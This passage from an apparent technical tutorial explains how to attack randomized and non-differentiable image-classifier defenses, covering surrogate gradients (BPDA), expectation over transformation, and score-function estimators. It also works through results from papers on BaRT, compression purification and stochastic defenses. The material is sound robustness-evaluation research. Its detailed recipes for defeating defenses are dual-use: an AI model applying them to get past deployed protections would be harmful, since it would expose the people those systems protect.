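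A surrogate can follow a function closely and still have slopes that lead the attacker the wrong way. *Generating Robust Adversarial Examples against Online Social Networks (OSNs)* (2023) points out that the Fourier series' error shrinks as the number of terms grows. But the slopes in the table become less useful, because they swing between positive and negative and spike at every half-integer. SABRE's smoothed rounding also had a slope with the wrong sign.

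There is little evidence about which smooth version works best. In *TAFIM*'s tests, the sine curve did better than the identity. Reich reports that, with real rounding on the forward pass, slopes from smooth approximations work better than a constant slope of 1.

Rounding coefficients is the main obstacle to differentiating JPEG, as *Neural Imaging Pipelines* (2019) found when building a differentiable version. JPEG also clips pixel values to the permitted range, and rounds and limits the entries of its quantization table. *Differentiable JPEG* (2024) models these steps too. On average, its output was 3.47 decibels closer to real JPEG than the best earlier version, which means less than half the squared error. At strong compression the gap was 9.51 decibels, or about a ninth of the squared error, so an attacker facing a low-quality JPEG defense has more reason to model these details. *Learned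 JPEG Compression for DNN Vision* (2026) instead rounds at random and derives smooth quantizers from the probabilities. Its purpose is better compression, and it criticizes earlier trainable versions of JPEG for relying heavily on rough approximations such as the straight-through estimator.

#### Thresholds

A threshold outputs 0 below some value $t$ and 1 above it. A clipped line replaces the jump with a ramp of width $w$:

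$$\tilde{g}(v) = \min\left(\max\left(\frac{v-t}{w}+\frac{1}{2},\ 0\right),\ 1\right).$$

The surrogate's slope is $1/w$ on the ramp and zero elsewhere, so the attacker can ignore thresholds that are out of reach. With a threshold of 0.5 on pixel values and a budget of 0.031, a pixel that starts at 0.20 can never cross the threshold. A pixel that can cross must start within 0.031 of the threshold, and the attack may move it another 0.031 away. A ramp that extends 0.062 to each side therefore covers every value such a pixel can take during the attack.

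If the backward pass used the identity, the unreachable thresholds would also contribute to the gradient. This does no harm when each pixel feeds one threshold. When a pixel feeds many, as in thermometer encoding or deeper in a network, the contributions from unreachable thresholds may outweigh those from reachable ones.

#### Maximum, vote and top-k

Some defenses select the largest of several values, and the selection doesn't change until another value overtakes it. The usual surrogate is softmax, which turns values $z_i$ into weights that sum to 1:

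$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}.$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how closely the weights resemble a strict choice. For values of 2.0, 1.5 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives the largest value a weight of 0.57, and a temperature of 0.1 gives it 0.993. The slope of that weight with respect to its own value is $p_1(1-p_1)/\tau$, which is 0.24 at a temperature of 1 and 0.07 at 0.1. At 0.01 the slope is about $10^{-20}$, so the surrogate is practically as flat as the step it replaced. Since BPDA keeps the real selection on the forward pass, the attacker can use a high temperature for the surrogate.

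The same idea works for layers that keep only the $k$ largest activations, as in the k-winners-take-all defense. The attacker puts a smooth ramp around the cutoff between the values the layer keeps and those it drops. A majority vote is even simpler to handle, because the attacker can average the models' raw scores instead. *The Efficacy of SHIELD under Different Threat Models* (2019) did this to attack SHIELD, a defense that combines JPEG compression with a vote among several models.

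#### Choices made at random

If a defense picks a resizing width at random from a fixed list, the choice doesn't depend on the image, so EOT alone is enough. A surrogate is needed when the image affects the probabilities, for example when a defense is more likely to delete pixels that look unusual.

Gumbel-softmax handles random choices whose probabilities depend on the image. The attacker draws a uniform random number $u_i$ between 0 and 1 for each option, adds $-\log(-\log u_i)$ to the logarithm of the option's probability, and picks the option with the largest total. This selects each option with exactly its intended probability. All the randomness is in the $u_i$, which don't depend on the image, so the attacker can hold them fixed. Replacing the choice of the largest total with a softmax then lets the gradient flow back into the probabilities.

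Bengio and colleagues analyze an alternative that needs no surrogate. Suppose a switch $h$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, where $p$ is a sigmoid function of an input $a$. If $L$ is the loss, the average of $(h-p)L$ is exactly the gradient of the expected loss with respect to $a$. For example, if $p$ is 0.5 and the loss is 3 with the switch on and 2 with it off, the estimate is 1.5 half the time and −1.0 the other half. The average, 0.25, is correct, but single estimates are far off. Subtracting a constant from the loss leaves the average unchanged and can reduce the noise. With a constant of 2.5, both outcomes give exactly 0.25. With many switches, no constant removes all the noise, so the attacker has to average over many runs.

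#### Trained networks and finite differences

When a step is too complicated to approximate by hand, the attacker can train a network to imitate it. This requires only pairs of inputs and outputs from the real step. However, the network is trained to match outputs, while BPDA uses its slopes, which can be wrong even when the outputs are close. For example, adding $0.001\sin(3000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 3.

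Finite differences are the last resort. They estimate slopes by changing the input and measuring what happens to the loss. Changing one value at a time is very expensive: a color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and measuring each one in both directions takes 301,056 runs for a single gradient. Bengio and colleagues describe a cheaper method, which changes all values at once in a random direction $v$. With entries of +1 or −1 in $v$, the estimate is

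$$\frac{L(x+\eta v)-L(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}\,v,$$

averaged over many directions.

For rounding, the distance $\eta$ must be large enough to cross some of the jumps. In the two-pixel defense, a distance of 0.01 gives a gradient estimate of zero for every direction. At 0.05, the estimated gradient of the score is (7.5, −7.5) for the direction (1, −1) and (2.5, 2.5) for (1, 1). The average of these two estimates, (5, −2.5), points in the same direction as the identity gradient (2, −1).

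A large image needs far more directions. On a 224 by 224 image, even 1,000 directions, which take 2,000 runs, would give an estimate whose cosine similarity to the true gradient is only about 0.08, where 1 is a perfect match. If the difficult step treats each pixel separately, the attacker can do much better by measuring the slopes of that step alone, which takes only two runs for all the pixels.

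### A barrage of transforms and a poor surrogate

The BaRT (Barrage of Random Transforms) defense applies randomly chosen image transforms, such as blurring, noise, color changes, cropping and JPEG compression, in random order before classification. Its designers trained small networks to imitate the transforms, used these networks as surrogates in a PGD attack, and reported robust accuracy 24 times that of earlier defenses.

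Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022), in *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, rebuilt the defense because the original code was unavailable, then tested how well those surrogates worked. They used 1,000 images from Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and a perturbation budget of 16/255. The defense applied ten transforms to each image. All the attacks ran for 40 steps, averaged over the defense's randomness, and differed only in how they computed the gradient.

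| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Trained surrogates | Identity | Exact where available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 26 transforms | 88.10 | 52.32 | 36.49 | 25.24 |
| Only the 21 differentiable ones | 87.43 | 65.28 | 41.25 | 26.06 |

On the full defense, the "exact" attack still needed trained surrogates for the five transforms without usable derivatives. It nevertheless left less than half the accuracy that the attack with trained surrogates throughout had left. The second row is a cleaner comparison because no transform there required a trained surrogate. The trained networks made the defense look 39 percentage points more robust than the exact gradient showed it to be. (JPEG counted as differentiable because Sitawarin and colleagues gave it Shin and Song's cubic rounding.)

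Sitawarin and colleagues offer four possible explanations. First, the surrogate networks' layers covered only small neighborhoods, so each output pixel could depend only on input pixels fewer than 11 positions away. Such a network can't imitate cropping, which moves pixels much farther in images 224 pixels wide. Second, training may have stopped at a poor solution. Third, the networks were trained on untouched images but, during the attack, received images that earlier transforms had altered. Fourth, the attack multiplies the derivatives of ten transforms together, so one bad surrogate can ruin the whole gradient.

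They did not test these explanations separately. The identity's better result fits the last explanation, because applying the identity ten times still gives the identity, while the errors of ten trained networks accumulate. If each network preserved 90% of the useful signal, only about 35% would be left after ten.

All the surrogate networks had reached a mean squared error below 0.01 per pixel. An error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.1 in pixel value, which is larger than the attacker's whole budget of 0.063. A surrogate could therefore meet that standard and still miss all of the attacker's changes.

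Sitawarin and colleagues recommend that future defenses of this kind use only differentiable transforms, so that other researchers can evaluate them reliably. An attacker still has to deal with defenses that use non-differentiable ones.

### Masking and real robustness in compression defenses

The exact gradient was the best one available against BaRT, but in *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) found a defense where it was useless. They studied purification by image compression, which compresses and reconstructs each image before classification to try to remove the perturbation. All the compressors except JPEG were neural networks, and some were trained to favor realism. A realistic compressor fills in plausible detail, such as the texture of leaves, where it has discarded the original.

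The attacks used the exact gradient, the identity, or a trained U-Net, a network that processes an image at several resolutions. The U-Net was trained on both clean and noisy images, which addresses one of the suspected faults of the BaRT surrogates. The results below are for a standard ImageNet classifier at a budget of 8/255. For JPEG, the "exact" gradient is computed with smooth rounding.

| Accuracy (%) | No attack | Exact | Identity | U-Net |
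|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73 | 78.72 | 3.18 | 0.02 |
| JPEG | 70.30 | 5.19 | 10.01 | 0.24 |
| HiFiC (realistic) | 61.53 | 6.65 | 32.19 | 7.98 |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02 | 8.60 | 33.58 | 12.12 |
| CRDR, high realism | 61.72 | 23.92 | 50.77 | 26.64 |

Hyperprior is differentiable, but its exact gradient didn't help the attack. In a 400-step test, replacing that gradient with random noise gave almost the same accuracy (78.74% against 79.18%). Either surrogate defeated the defense. This is gradient masking, and an evaluator who trusted the exact gradient would have reported nearly perfect robustness.

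On CRDR, the exact gradient was stronger than both surrogates, which Räber and colleagues take as evidence that CRDR's robustness isn't just masking. They found an exception at a budget of 16/255, where accuracy on the realistic version fell to 7.98% with the U-Net and 13.93% with the exact gradient. This difference probably reflects the number of steps, although they suggest that masking increases at large budgets. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the exact one for only 10. In a separate test on 5,000 images, 100 steps with the exact gradient reduced accuracy to 2.54%.

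The extra steps also affect the main result. At 8/255, the accuracy of the realistic CRDR fell from 24.36% after 10 steps to 8.86% after 100 and 6.46% after 400. The low-realism version fell from 8.56% to 1.52%. The realistic version still kept a larger share of its clean accuracy, about 10% compared with 3%, but most of the apparent robustness at this budget was gone.

Räber and colleagues conclude that realism offers inherent robustness and that gradient masking doesn't explain it. As evidence, they report that the loss surface was about equally rough at both realism levels. But both surfaces were about six times as rough as the bare classifier's, and they concede that CRDR still masks gradients to some extent. Their results support the narrower conclusion that realism made CRDR harder to attack without noticeably increasing its masking. Adding CRDR to eleven classifiers that were already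 robust lowered their accuracy under attack in every case, by 5 to 8 points at 8/255. They suggest that compression discards details these classifiers rely on, or that the classifiers are overfitted to the kind of noise PGD produces, but they leave the question open.

They also found two useful surrogates that required no training. The first was a shortened version of a loop, which can be a good surrogate for the whole loop. Against a defense that compressed each image with JPEG 50 times in a row, computing the attack through a single round left 7.10% accuracy, compared with 67.92% when computing it through all 50. The second was the same compressor at a different setting. Against the most realistic CRDR setting, gradients from a less realistic setting reduced accuracy to 21.18%, compared with 24.32% for gradients from the defense's own setting.

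A trained U-Net produced no useful gradient against purification by a diffusion model, whose output varies widely from run to run.

### Checking a surrogate

Where an exact gradient exists, the attacker can compare the surrogate with it. For PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the comparison should measure how often the two gradients agree in sign, since PGD uses only the sign. A random vector agrees on about half the pixels. Even when the difficult step has no exact gradient, similar steps may have one. Twenty-one of BaRT's transforms had exact gradients, and running the attack on those alone would have exposed the weakness of the trained surrogates before they were used for the other five. The attacker should compare gradients over the whole chain of steps as well as for each step, because small errors multiply.

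If the step has no exact gradient, comparing tiny changes in the loss can't test the surrogate, for the same reason that it can't detect rounding. The attacker can use larger changes instead. They shift every pixel by a few levels in the direction given by the surrogate, run the real defense, and compare the rise in the loss with the rise from random shifts of the same size. If the surrogate's direction does no better than random over a few hundred images, its gradient is just noise. Räber and colleagues' test with random gradients applies the same logic to a complete attack.

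A surrogate that passes may still be worse than another. In the results for BaRT and Hyperprior, neither the exact gradient nor a trained network is always the best choice. It makes sense to try the identity first, then a smooth version of the non-differentiable step, the exact gradient if there is one, and a trained network, using the same number of attack steps for each.

For a deterministic defense, the evaluator should count an image as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose there are 1,000 images, and one attack replaces the non-differentiable step with the identity on the backward pass, while another replaces it with a trained network. The first fools images 1 to 600 and the second fools images 401 to 900. Accuracy is 40% under the first attack and 50% under the second, but both attacks fail on only 100 images, so the defense's robust accuracy is at most 10%.

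## Averaging gradients over random copies of a defense

BPDA gives the attacker a usable gradient for one run of a defense. If the defense is random, a step that helps on that run may do nothing on the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) deals with this, though it was invented to make adversarial examples that work in the physical world.

Someone who prints an adversarial image can't control the angle, distance or lighting of the photographs that a classifier will see, and small changes in any of these often restore the correct label. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, put these changes inside the optimization. They described them as a distribution $T$ of transformations $t$, such as rotation, rescaling and added noise. They then looked for an image $x'$ that maximized the average log-probability of a chosen wrong class $y_t$,

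$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\left[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\right],$$

while staying visually close to the original. At each gradient step they sampled transformations and differentiated through them. For solid objects, the transformation was the rendering of the object's surface pattern in a random pose. Once the pose is fixed, every rendered pixel is a weighted sum of pattern pixels plus a constant, so the derivative is simple.

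The 2017 paper's best-known example is a 3D-printed turtle. In 100 photographs from varied viewpoints, the classifier labeled it a rifle 82 times, something else wrong 16 times and a turtle twice. The attack was less reliable on a printed baseball, which was classified as the intended target, espresso, in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. The paper also observes that a wider range of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A random defense may therefore make the attack harder within a fixed perturbation budget, as well as making its gradient noisy.

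In 2018, Athalye and colleagues applied the method to random defenses, where the defender supplies the transformations. This is easier in one respect, because a white-box attacker can read the distribution of transformations in the defense's code, while the turtle's makers had to guess at camera noise and printing errors.

### The gradient of an average loss

Let $\omega$ stand for all the random values in one run of the defense, $p(\omega)$ for their probability and $L(x,\omega)$ for the resulting loss. The attacker wants to increase the average loss,

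$$J(x)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}[L(x,\omega)]=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\,L(x,\omega).$$

The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and the probabilities are constants, so

$$\nabla_x J(x)=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega)\,\nabla_x L(x,\omega)=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\nabla_x L(x,\omega)\right].$$

For continuous noise, an integral replaces the sum.

With only 32 possible widths, as in the hypothetical resizing defense, the attacker could run every one and compute this exactly. But if the defense also pads the resized image to 331 by 331 pixels at a random position, there are 12,528 outcomes, and with continuous noise there are infinitely many. The attacker therefore draws $m$ independent values $\omega_1,\dots,\omega_m$ and uses

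$$\hat{g}=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x^t,\omega_i),\qquad x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\hat{g})\right).$$

The estimate $\hat{g}$ is unbiased even with a single copy, so its average over many repetitions approaches the true gradient. Some attacks sum the gradients instead of averaging them, which gives the same signs.

### BPDA inside the averaging loop

Many defenses are both random and non-differentiable. The attacker then runs the real defense $m$ times and uses the surrogate function on each backward pass:

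```
x_adv = random starting point within the budget
repeat T times:
    total = 0
    repeat m times:
        w = new random draw
        z = step_with_surrogate(before(x_adv, w), w)
        total = total + L(after(z, w), y)
    g = gradient of (total / m) at x_adv
    x_adv = x_adv + alpha * sign(g)
    x_adv = clip x_adv to the budget and to [0, 1]
return x_adv
```

`step_with_surrogate` is the function from the BPDA attack, except that it also receives the draw `w`. The real step and its surrogate must use the same draw. If the real step shifts the image three pixels to the left, a surrogate that shifts it five to the right will assign the gradient to the wrong pixels.

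The BPDA attack on a deterministic defense stops at the first misclassification, but this loop continues because that misclassification may be due to chance. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, added a second check to address this. Their purification defense applies 1,500 small random updates to each image and averages the classifier's scores over many purified copies. Differentiating through these updates was infeasible, so they used the identity as the surrogate. They used 15 copies per step. Whenever those copies gave a wrong label, the attack tested the image on 150 separate copies and counted a success only if the label was still wrong. Using 150 copies at every step would have required an enormous amount of computation.

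The combination is still in use. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes a defense that probes a recording, decides whether to purify it, and classifies it. The attack runs for 20 steps with 8 copies per step, and every copy goes through the whole pipeline, including the decision whether to purify.

### When the exchange holds

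Swapping the gradient and the average is valid under three conditions. First, the image must not affect the probabilities of the draws. Second, for each draw, the loss must be a continuous function of the image and differentiable almost everywhere, which allows the kinks in an ordinary neural network but not jumps. Third, the gradients must have a bound whose average over the draws is finite, which can fail if they are extremely large on rare draws. Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues (2019), in *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning*, point out that a differentiable loss is normally enough to justify the swap and that this method can't be used with a discontinuous one.

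Averaging gradients alone fails when a defense adds uniform random noise and then rounds. The average output has a slope of 1, which is why the identity suits rounding, but the slope in each run is 0, so the average of the slopes is also 0. If the attacker treats rounding as the identity on the backward pass, each run has a slope of 1, and so does the average.

If a defense has no continuous noise before the rounding step, as when it picks one of 32 widths at random and then rounds, the average loss is a step function. The average of the gradients still equals the gradient of the average loss almost everywhere, but both are zero there, so they don't help the attacker. The attacker needs a surrogate gradient for the rounding step in each copy, however many copies are averaged.

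### Random choices that depend on the image

A defense may delete unusual-looking pixels more often than ordinary ones. The probabilities then depend on the image, and the attacker has to differentiate them too. Writing them as $p(\omega;x)$ and applying the product rule gives

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{\omega}p(\omega;x)\,\nabla_x L(x,\omega)+\sum_{\omega}L(x,\omega)\,\nabla_x p(\omega;x).$$

The first sum is the plain EOT average. The second measures how changing the image changes the odds of each draw. To estimate it by sampling, the attacker needs to write it as an average, which the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$ makes possible:

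$$\nabla_x J=\mathbb{E}_{\omega}\left[\nabla_x L(x,\omega)+L(x,\omega)\,\nabla_x\log p(\omega;x)\right].$$

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, derive this two-term formula for training networks with random parts.

Leaving out the second term can reverse the attack. Suppose a defense applies a filter with probability $x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. The loss is $1+0.5x$ with the filter and $3+0.5x$ without it. The average loss is

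$$x(1+0.5x)+(1-x)(3+0.5x)=3-1.5x,$$

so the attacker should darken the pixel. Plain EOT gives a slope of +0.5 and brightens it. Brightening does raise the loss slightly whether or not the defense applies the filter, but it also makes the filter more likely, and the filter removes most of the damage.

In code, the attacker can add `detach(loss) * log_p(w, x_adv)` to the loss of each copy, but the resulting gradient estimate is noisy. At $x=0.5$ in this example, the second term averages −2, but it is 2.5 on half the runs and −6.5 on the other half. Subtracting a constant from the loss reduces this noise, as with the random switches that Bengio and colleagues studied. However, Schulman and colleagues note that the variance often grows in proportion to the number of random variables. *Extending Pathwise Gradients to Discrete Random Variables via Finite-Order Relaxation* (2026) also describes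 the method as general and unbiased under suitable conditions, but potentially high in variance.

The same formula handles Gaussian noise followed by a step with no gradient. If the defense adds noise $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to the image, then the noisy image $x+\delta$ is a random draw whose distribution depends on $x$, and the gradient of the average output is

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}[F(x+\delta)]=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\delta}{\sigma^2}\,F(x+\delta)\right].$$

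This uses only the outputs $F$, so it works even if the classifier returns just a label. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) tried it as an attack in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* and found it quite weak. They suspected that the variance was too high.

The attacker can often avoid the extra term by rewriting the randomness. Suppose the defense draws noise uniformly between 0 and $\theta$, where $\theta$ depends on the image, and the loss equals the noise. The average loss is $\theta/2$, so its slope in $\theta$ is 1/2. The log-probability formula gives −1/2 because it omits the change in the range of possible values. Mohamed and colleagues use this failure as a warning. If the attacker writes the noise as $\theta u$, with $u$ uniform between 0 and 1, the slope on each run is $u$, which averages to the correct 1/2. Gumbel-softmax is a similar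 rewriting for random choices from a list, though its softmax introduces an approximation.

This applies to the defense in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025), which computes the amount of noise from the image. The paper's BPDA and EOT attack recalculates that amount at every step, so the forward pass is correct. But if the identity were the surrogate for the whole purifier, the gradient would carry no information about how to change the noise level. The audio attack has this limitation because it treats the whole defense as the identity on the backward pass. Its forward pass includes the decision to purify, but its gradient can't steer the recording toward a more favorable decision.

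An attack can succeed without the missing term. Stochastic activation pruning drops neurons with probabilities that depend on their activations, yet summing plain gradients over ten draws was enough to break it.

### What more copies buy

If one pixel's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ from run to run, the sum of $m$ independent copies has variance $m\sigma^2$. Dividing the sum by $m$ divides its variance by $m^2$, so

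$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat g)=\frac{\sigma^2}{m}.$$

PGD cares only about the sign. For a pixel whose gradient has mean $\mu>0$ and normally distributed noise, the chance that the average has the right sign is $\Phi(\mu\sqrt{m}/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 1, this gives:

| Copies | Standard deviation of the average | Chance of the right sign |
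|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 54% |
| 10 | 0.32 | 62% |
| 100 | 0.10 | 84% |
| 400 | 0.05 | 98% |

If the mean were 0.05, the attacker would need four times as many copies for the same reliability.

An attack can make progress even when a pixel's sign has only a 54% chance of being right, because each step moves every pixel at once. If all the pixels were like this one, on average 54% would move the right way and 46% the wrong way, so the step would still increase the loss by about 8% as much as a step with perfect signs, to first order. With ten copies, this would rise to about 25%.

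Averaging over more copies reduces only the noise in the gradient estimate. If a surrogate has the wrong slope, the average converges to the wrong gradient, and using a thousand copies instead of ten makes the attacker move in that wrong direction more consistently. This is why averaging didn't fix the attack on BaRT that used poorly trained surrogate networks.

Nor do extra copies smooth out a loss surface that is rough from one image to the next. For that, Eustratiadis and colleagues also average over $k$ nearby images, each with its own small Gaussian shift $\eta_j$:

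$$\hat g=\frac{1}{km}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\nabla_x L(x+\eta_j,\omega_i).$$

They found the two kinds of averaging complementary. The cost multiplies, though: ten nearby images and ten copies take 100 runs per step.

### Losses, probabilities or logits

So far the attacker has averaged losses. But many random defenses run several copies themselves and combine the outputs before choosing a label, and the attacker can do the same before computing the loss. Let $F(x,\omega)$ be the classifier's raw scores, or logits, and $p_y(x,\omega)$ the probability that softmax assigns to the true class. Using cross-entropy for the first two, the attacker can increase

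$$\hat J_{\text{loss}}=-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\log p_y(x,\omega_i),$$

$$\hat J_{\text{prob}}=-\log\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m p_y(x,\omega_i)\right),$$

$$\hat J_{\text{logit}}=L\left(\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m F(x,\omega_i),\,y\right).$$

EOT has referred to more than one of these averages. The 2017 objective averages log-probabilities, while the formula in the 2018 paper averages the classifier's outputs.

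Copies of the defense can disagree about the same image. For example, with two classes, three copies might assign probabilities of 0.01, 0.90 and 0.90 to the true class. The last column below shows how much weight the attack gives to the first copy, which it has already fooled, when it combines the gradients of the three score gaps.

| What the attacker averages | Average | Weight on the fooled copy |
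|---|---|---|
| Losses | 1.61 | 83% |
| Probabilities of the true class | 0.60 | 5% |
| Logits, true class minus wrong class | −0.07 | 33% |

A defense that averages probabilities still classifies this image correctly, with 0.60 for the true class. To change its answer, the attacker has to lower the true-class probability on the second and third copies, and averaging probabilities puts 95% of the weight on them. Averaging losses puts most of the weight on the first copy, whose true-class probability can hardly fall any further. Averaging logits makes the attack appear to have succeeded already, because one very confident mistake outweighs two moderately confident correct answers.

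The natural choice is therefore to average the same quantity the defense averages. Sitawarin and colleagues defined their rebuilt random-transformation defense by its average probabilities. Hill and colleagues averaged logits in their defense and used the same average inside the attack's loss. For a defense that predicts from a single run, an attack that averages losses searches for an image that fools as many runs as possible, and the average probability of the true class is a smooth proxy for the chance that a run is correct.

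A majority vote has no useful gradient, so attacking one also requires a surrogate. Smoothed classifiers use such a vote: they add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image and return the most common label, which makes it possible to prove a level of robustness. To attack them, Salman and colleagues replaced the vote with the average softmax probability. They stress that this objective differs from the average loss, which earlier attacks on smoothed classifiers had used with little success.

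The attack that most closely matches the defense isn't necessarily the strongest. When the classifier is very confident, the gradient of softmax almost vanishes, which is partly why Sitawarin and colleagues tried averaging logits.

#### Which estimates are biased

Averaging losses gives an unbiased gradient for the average loss, but averaging probabilities inside a logarithm gives a biased estimate, because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of logarithms. Suppose the probability of the true class is 0.2 on half the runs and 0.8 on the other half. The loss at the average probability is $-\log 0.5=0.69$, but the estimate averages 0.92 with one copy and 0.80 with two, and approaches 0.69 only as the number of copies grows.

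For PGD in the $\ell_\infty$ norm, this particular bias doesn't matter. With $\bar p$ for the average probability over the $m$ copies,

$$\nabla_x\hat J_{\text{prob}}=-\frac{1}{\bar p}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\nabla_x p_y(x,\omega_i).$$

The average on the right is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected probability. The factor $1/\bar p$ is positive and the same for every pixel, so it changes the gradient's length but none of its signs. The full estimate, which includes this factor, is biased, but Salman and colleagues found that it gave their strongest attacks.

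Applying cross-entropy to averaged logits also gives a biased gradient estimate. Sitawarin and colleagues instead used the highest average score among the wrong classes minus the true class's average score, and call the resulting gradient estimate unbiased because this loss is linear. Strictly, that holds only if the same wrong class scores highest in every sample, because taking a maximum is not linear. In a targeted attack with a fixed wrong class, the difference of scores is linear, so the estimate is unbiased.

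The choice of objective also affects memory use. With averaged losses, the attacker can process one copy at a time and add up the gradients. The other two objectives require the average output before the backward passes. An attacker who can't hold all $m$ copies in memory can run them once to get the average, then replay the same random draws one at a time for the backward passes.

### Implementation errors

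An attack that draws $m$ random values at the start and reuses them at every step optimizes against those $m$ versions of the defense rather than the average over all versions, so it may fail on a newly drawn one. Athalye and colleagues found this fault in the original evaluation of a random resizing defense, whose attack used a small fixed set of resizing patterns.

Extra steps don't help when the draws are fixed, as the example pixel shows. With ten fixed draws, the average gradient has a 38% chance of having the wrong sign. If it does, and the gradient stays roughly constant, the pixel moves the wrong way at every step. With ten new draws at each of 100 steps, the pixel moves the right way about 62 times and the wrong way about 38 times. Before clipping, it ends up on the right side of its starting point about 99% of the time.

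Some reuse of random draws is defensible. For 3D objects, Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 poses and kept up to 80% of them from one step to the next because rendering took a lot of computation, so each batch had at least 8 new poses. Salman and colleagues reused the same noise throughout an attack and suggest that this stabilizes the attack. Either kind of reuse is justified if the final image works as well on new draws as on the ones the attacker used.

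Copies can also be less independent than they look. To save time, attackers usually stack $m$ copies of an image into one batch. If the defense's code draws one random width per batch, all the copies are identical and the average is no better than a single run. Partial sharing is harder to notice. If the gradients of any two copies have correlation $\rho$, the variance of their average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

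If the gradients from different copies have a correlation of 0.1, averaging 100 of them reduces the variance about as much as averaging nine independent ones. This could happen if a defense chose the order of its transforms once per batch but their strengths separately for each image. Printing the gradients of a few copies shows whether they are identical, but detecting a partial correlation like this one requires measuring it.

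Taking the sign of each copy's gradient before averaging turns the average into a vote, which can give the wrong direction. *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from network training in which a gradient is 4 with probability 1/4 and −1 with probability 3/4. Its mean is +0.25, but the mean of its signs is −0.5. An attacker who used the vote would tend to move the pixel the wrong way, and adding copies would make that mistake more likely. *Better Convergence Guarantees for Sign-Based Momentum Methods* (2025) notes that one well-known proof for sign-based training assumes noise with a single, symmetric peak, which many kinds of noise don't have. Even with normal noise, voting on the example pixel takes about 157 copies to match the reliability of averaging 100 gradients.

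These three mistakes weaken the attack and make the defense look too good. Reusing the attack's random seed at test time makes it look too weak, because the defense then repeats the draws that the attacker optimized against, which the threat model doesn't allow the attacker to know. Sitawarin and colleagues generated each adversarial example once and tested it ten times, with a different seed each time. Resetting the seed before every forward pass, perhaps to make results reproducible, is worse. Every attack step then uses the same draws, and the overfitting goes unnoticed because the test uses them too.

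## Choosing the number of copies, the number of steps and the optimizer

An attack that takes $k$ steps and averages the gradient over $m$ copies at each step computes $k \times m$ gradients per image. With 200 steps and 10 copies, that is 2,000 gradients per image, or two million for a test set of 1,000 images. The same 2,000 gradients per image would also allow 2,000 steps with one copy each, or 20 steps with 100 copies.

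*On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) uses this product to compare attacks of equal strength. The product doesn't always match the running time, as the paper's appendix explains. Ten copies take ten passes per step if one copy of each image already fills the memory, but only one pass if all ten fit. The attack in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) could not fit all its copies in memory at once. It improved substantially when the number of copies rose from one to five, but going from five to ten added little and made it much slower.

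### Breaking random defenses with one copy

Evaluators had come to treat averaging as a standard requirement for attacking random defenses. Gao and colleagues tested this by rerunning five published attacks that used averaging, but with a single copy per step. They otherwise changed only the number of steps and the step size.

| Defense | Original steps × copies | Success | Steps with one copy | Success |
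|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| k-winners-take-all | 100 × 1,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test that flags adversarial examples | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The single-copy attack needed steps 100 times smaller than the original attack's for random cropping, about 25 times smaller for k-winners-take-all, and half as large for the statistical test. The k-winners-take-all defense isn't random, but its gradient jumps from one point to the next, so the original attack averaged over noise that it added to the image. That attack also raised the number of copies from 100 to 20,000 as it ran, so the 1,000 in the table is a middle value and the true total was about 1.2 million gradients.

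The table doesn't show that one copy is more efficient, because the original attackers wanted to break these defenses and had no reason to limit computation. A separate test gave every attack the same amount of computation, 50 gradients per image, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 8/255. The defense rotated each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees.

| Attack | 10 steps × 5 copies | 50 steps × 1 copy |
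|---|---|---|
| Any wrong class | 100% | 100% |
| One chosen wrong class | 99.0% | 99.0% |

Both ways of using the gradients worked almost perfectly. This shows that one copy is enough against random rotation, but the results are too close to perfect to show which attack is better.

### How small steps average

Gao and colleagues explain their result by saying that an iterative attack already averages across its steps. In the example from the discussion of copies, a single-copy step moves a pixel the right way 54% of the time. After many steps, the pixel's position reflects how many more correct moves than wrong ones it has made. Clipping limits this averaging because the pixel can't move past the edge of the budget. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, four net moves take the pixel from the center to the edge, and further moves in that direction have no effect. With steps of 0.5/255,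 reaching the edge takes 16 net moves.

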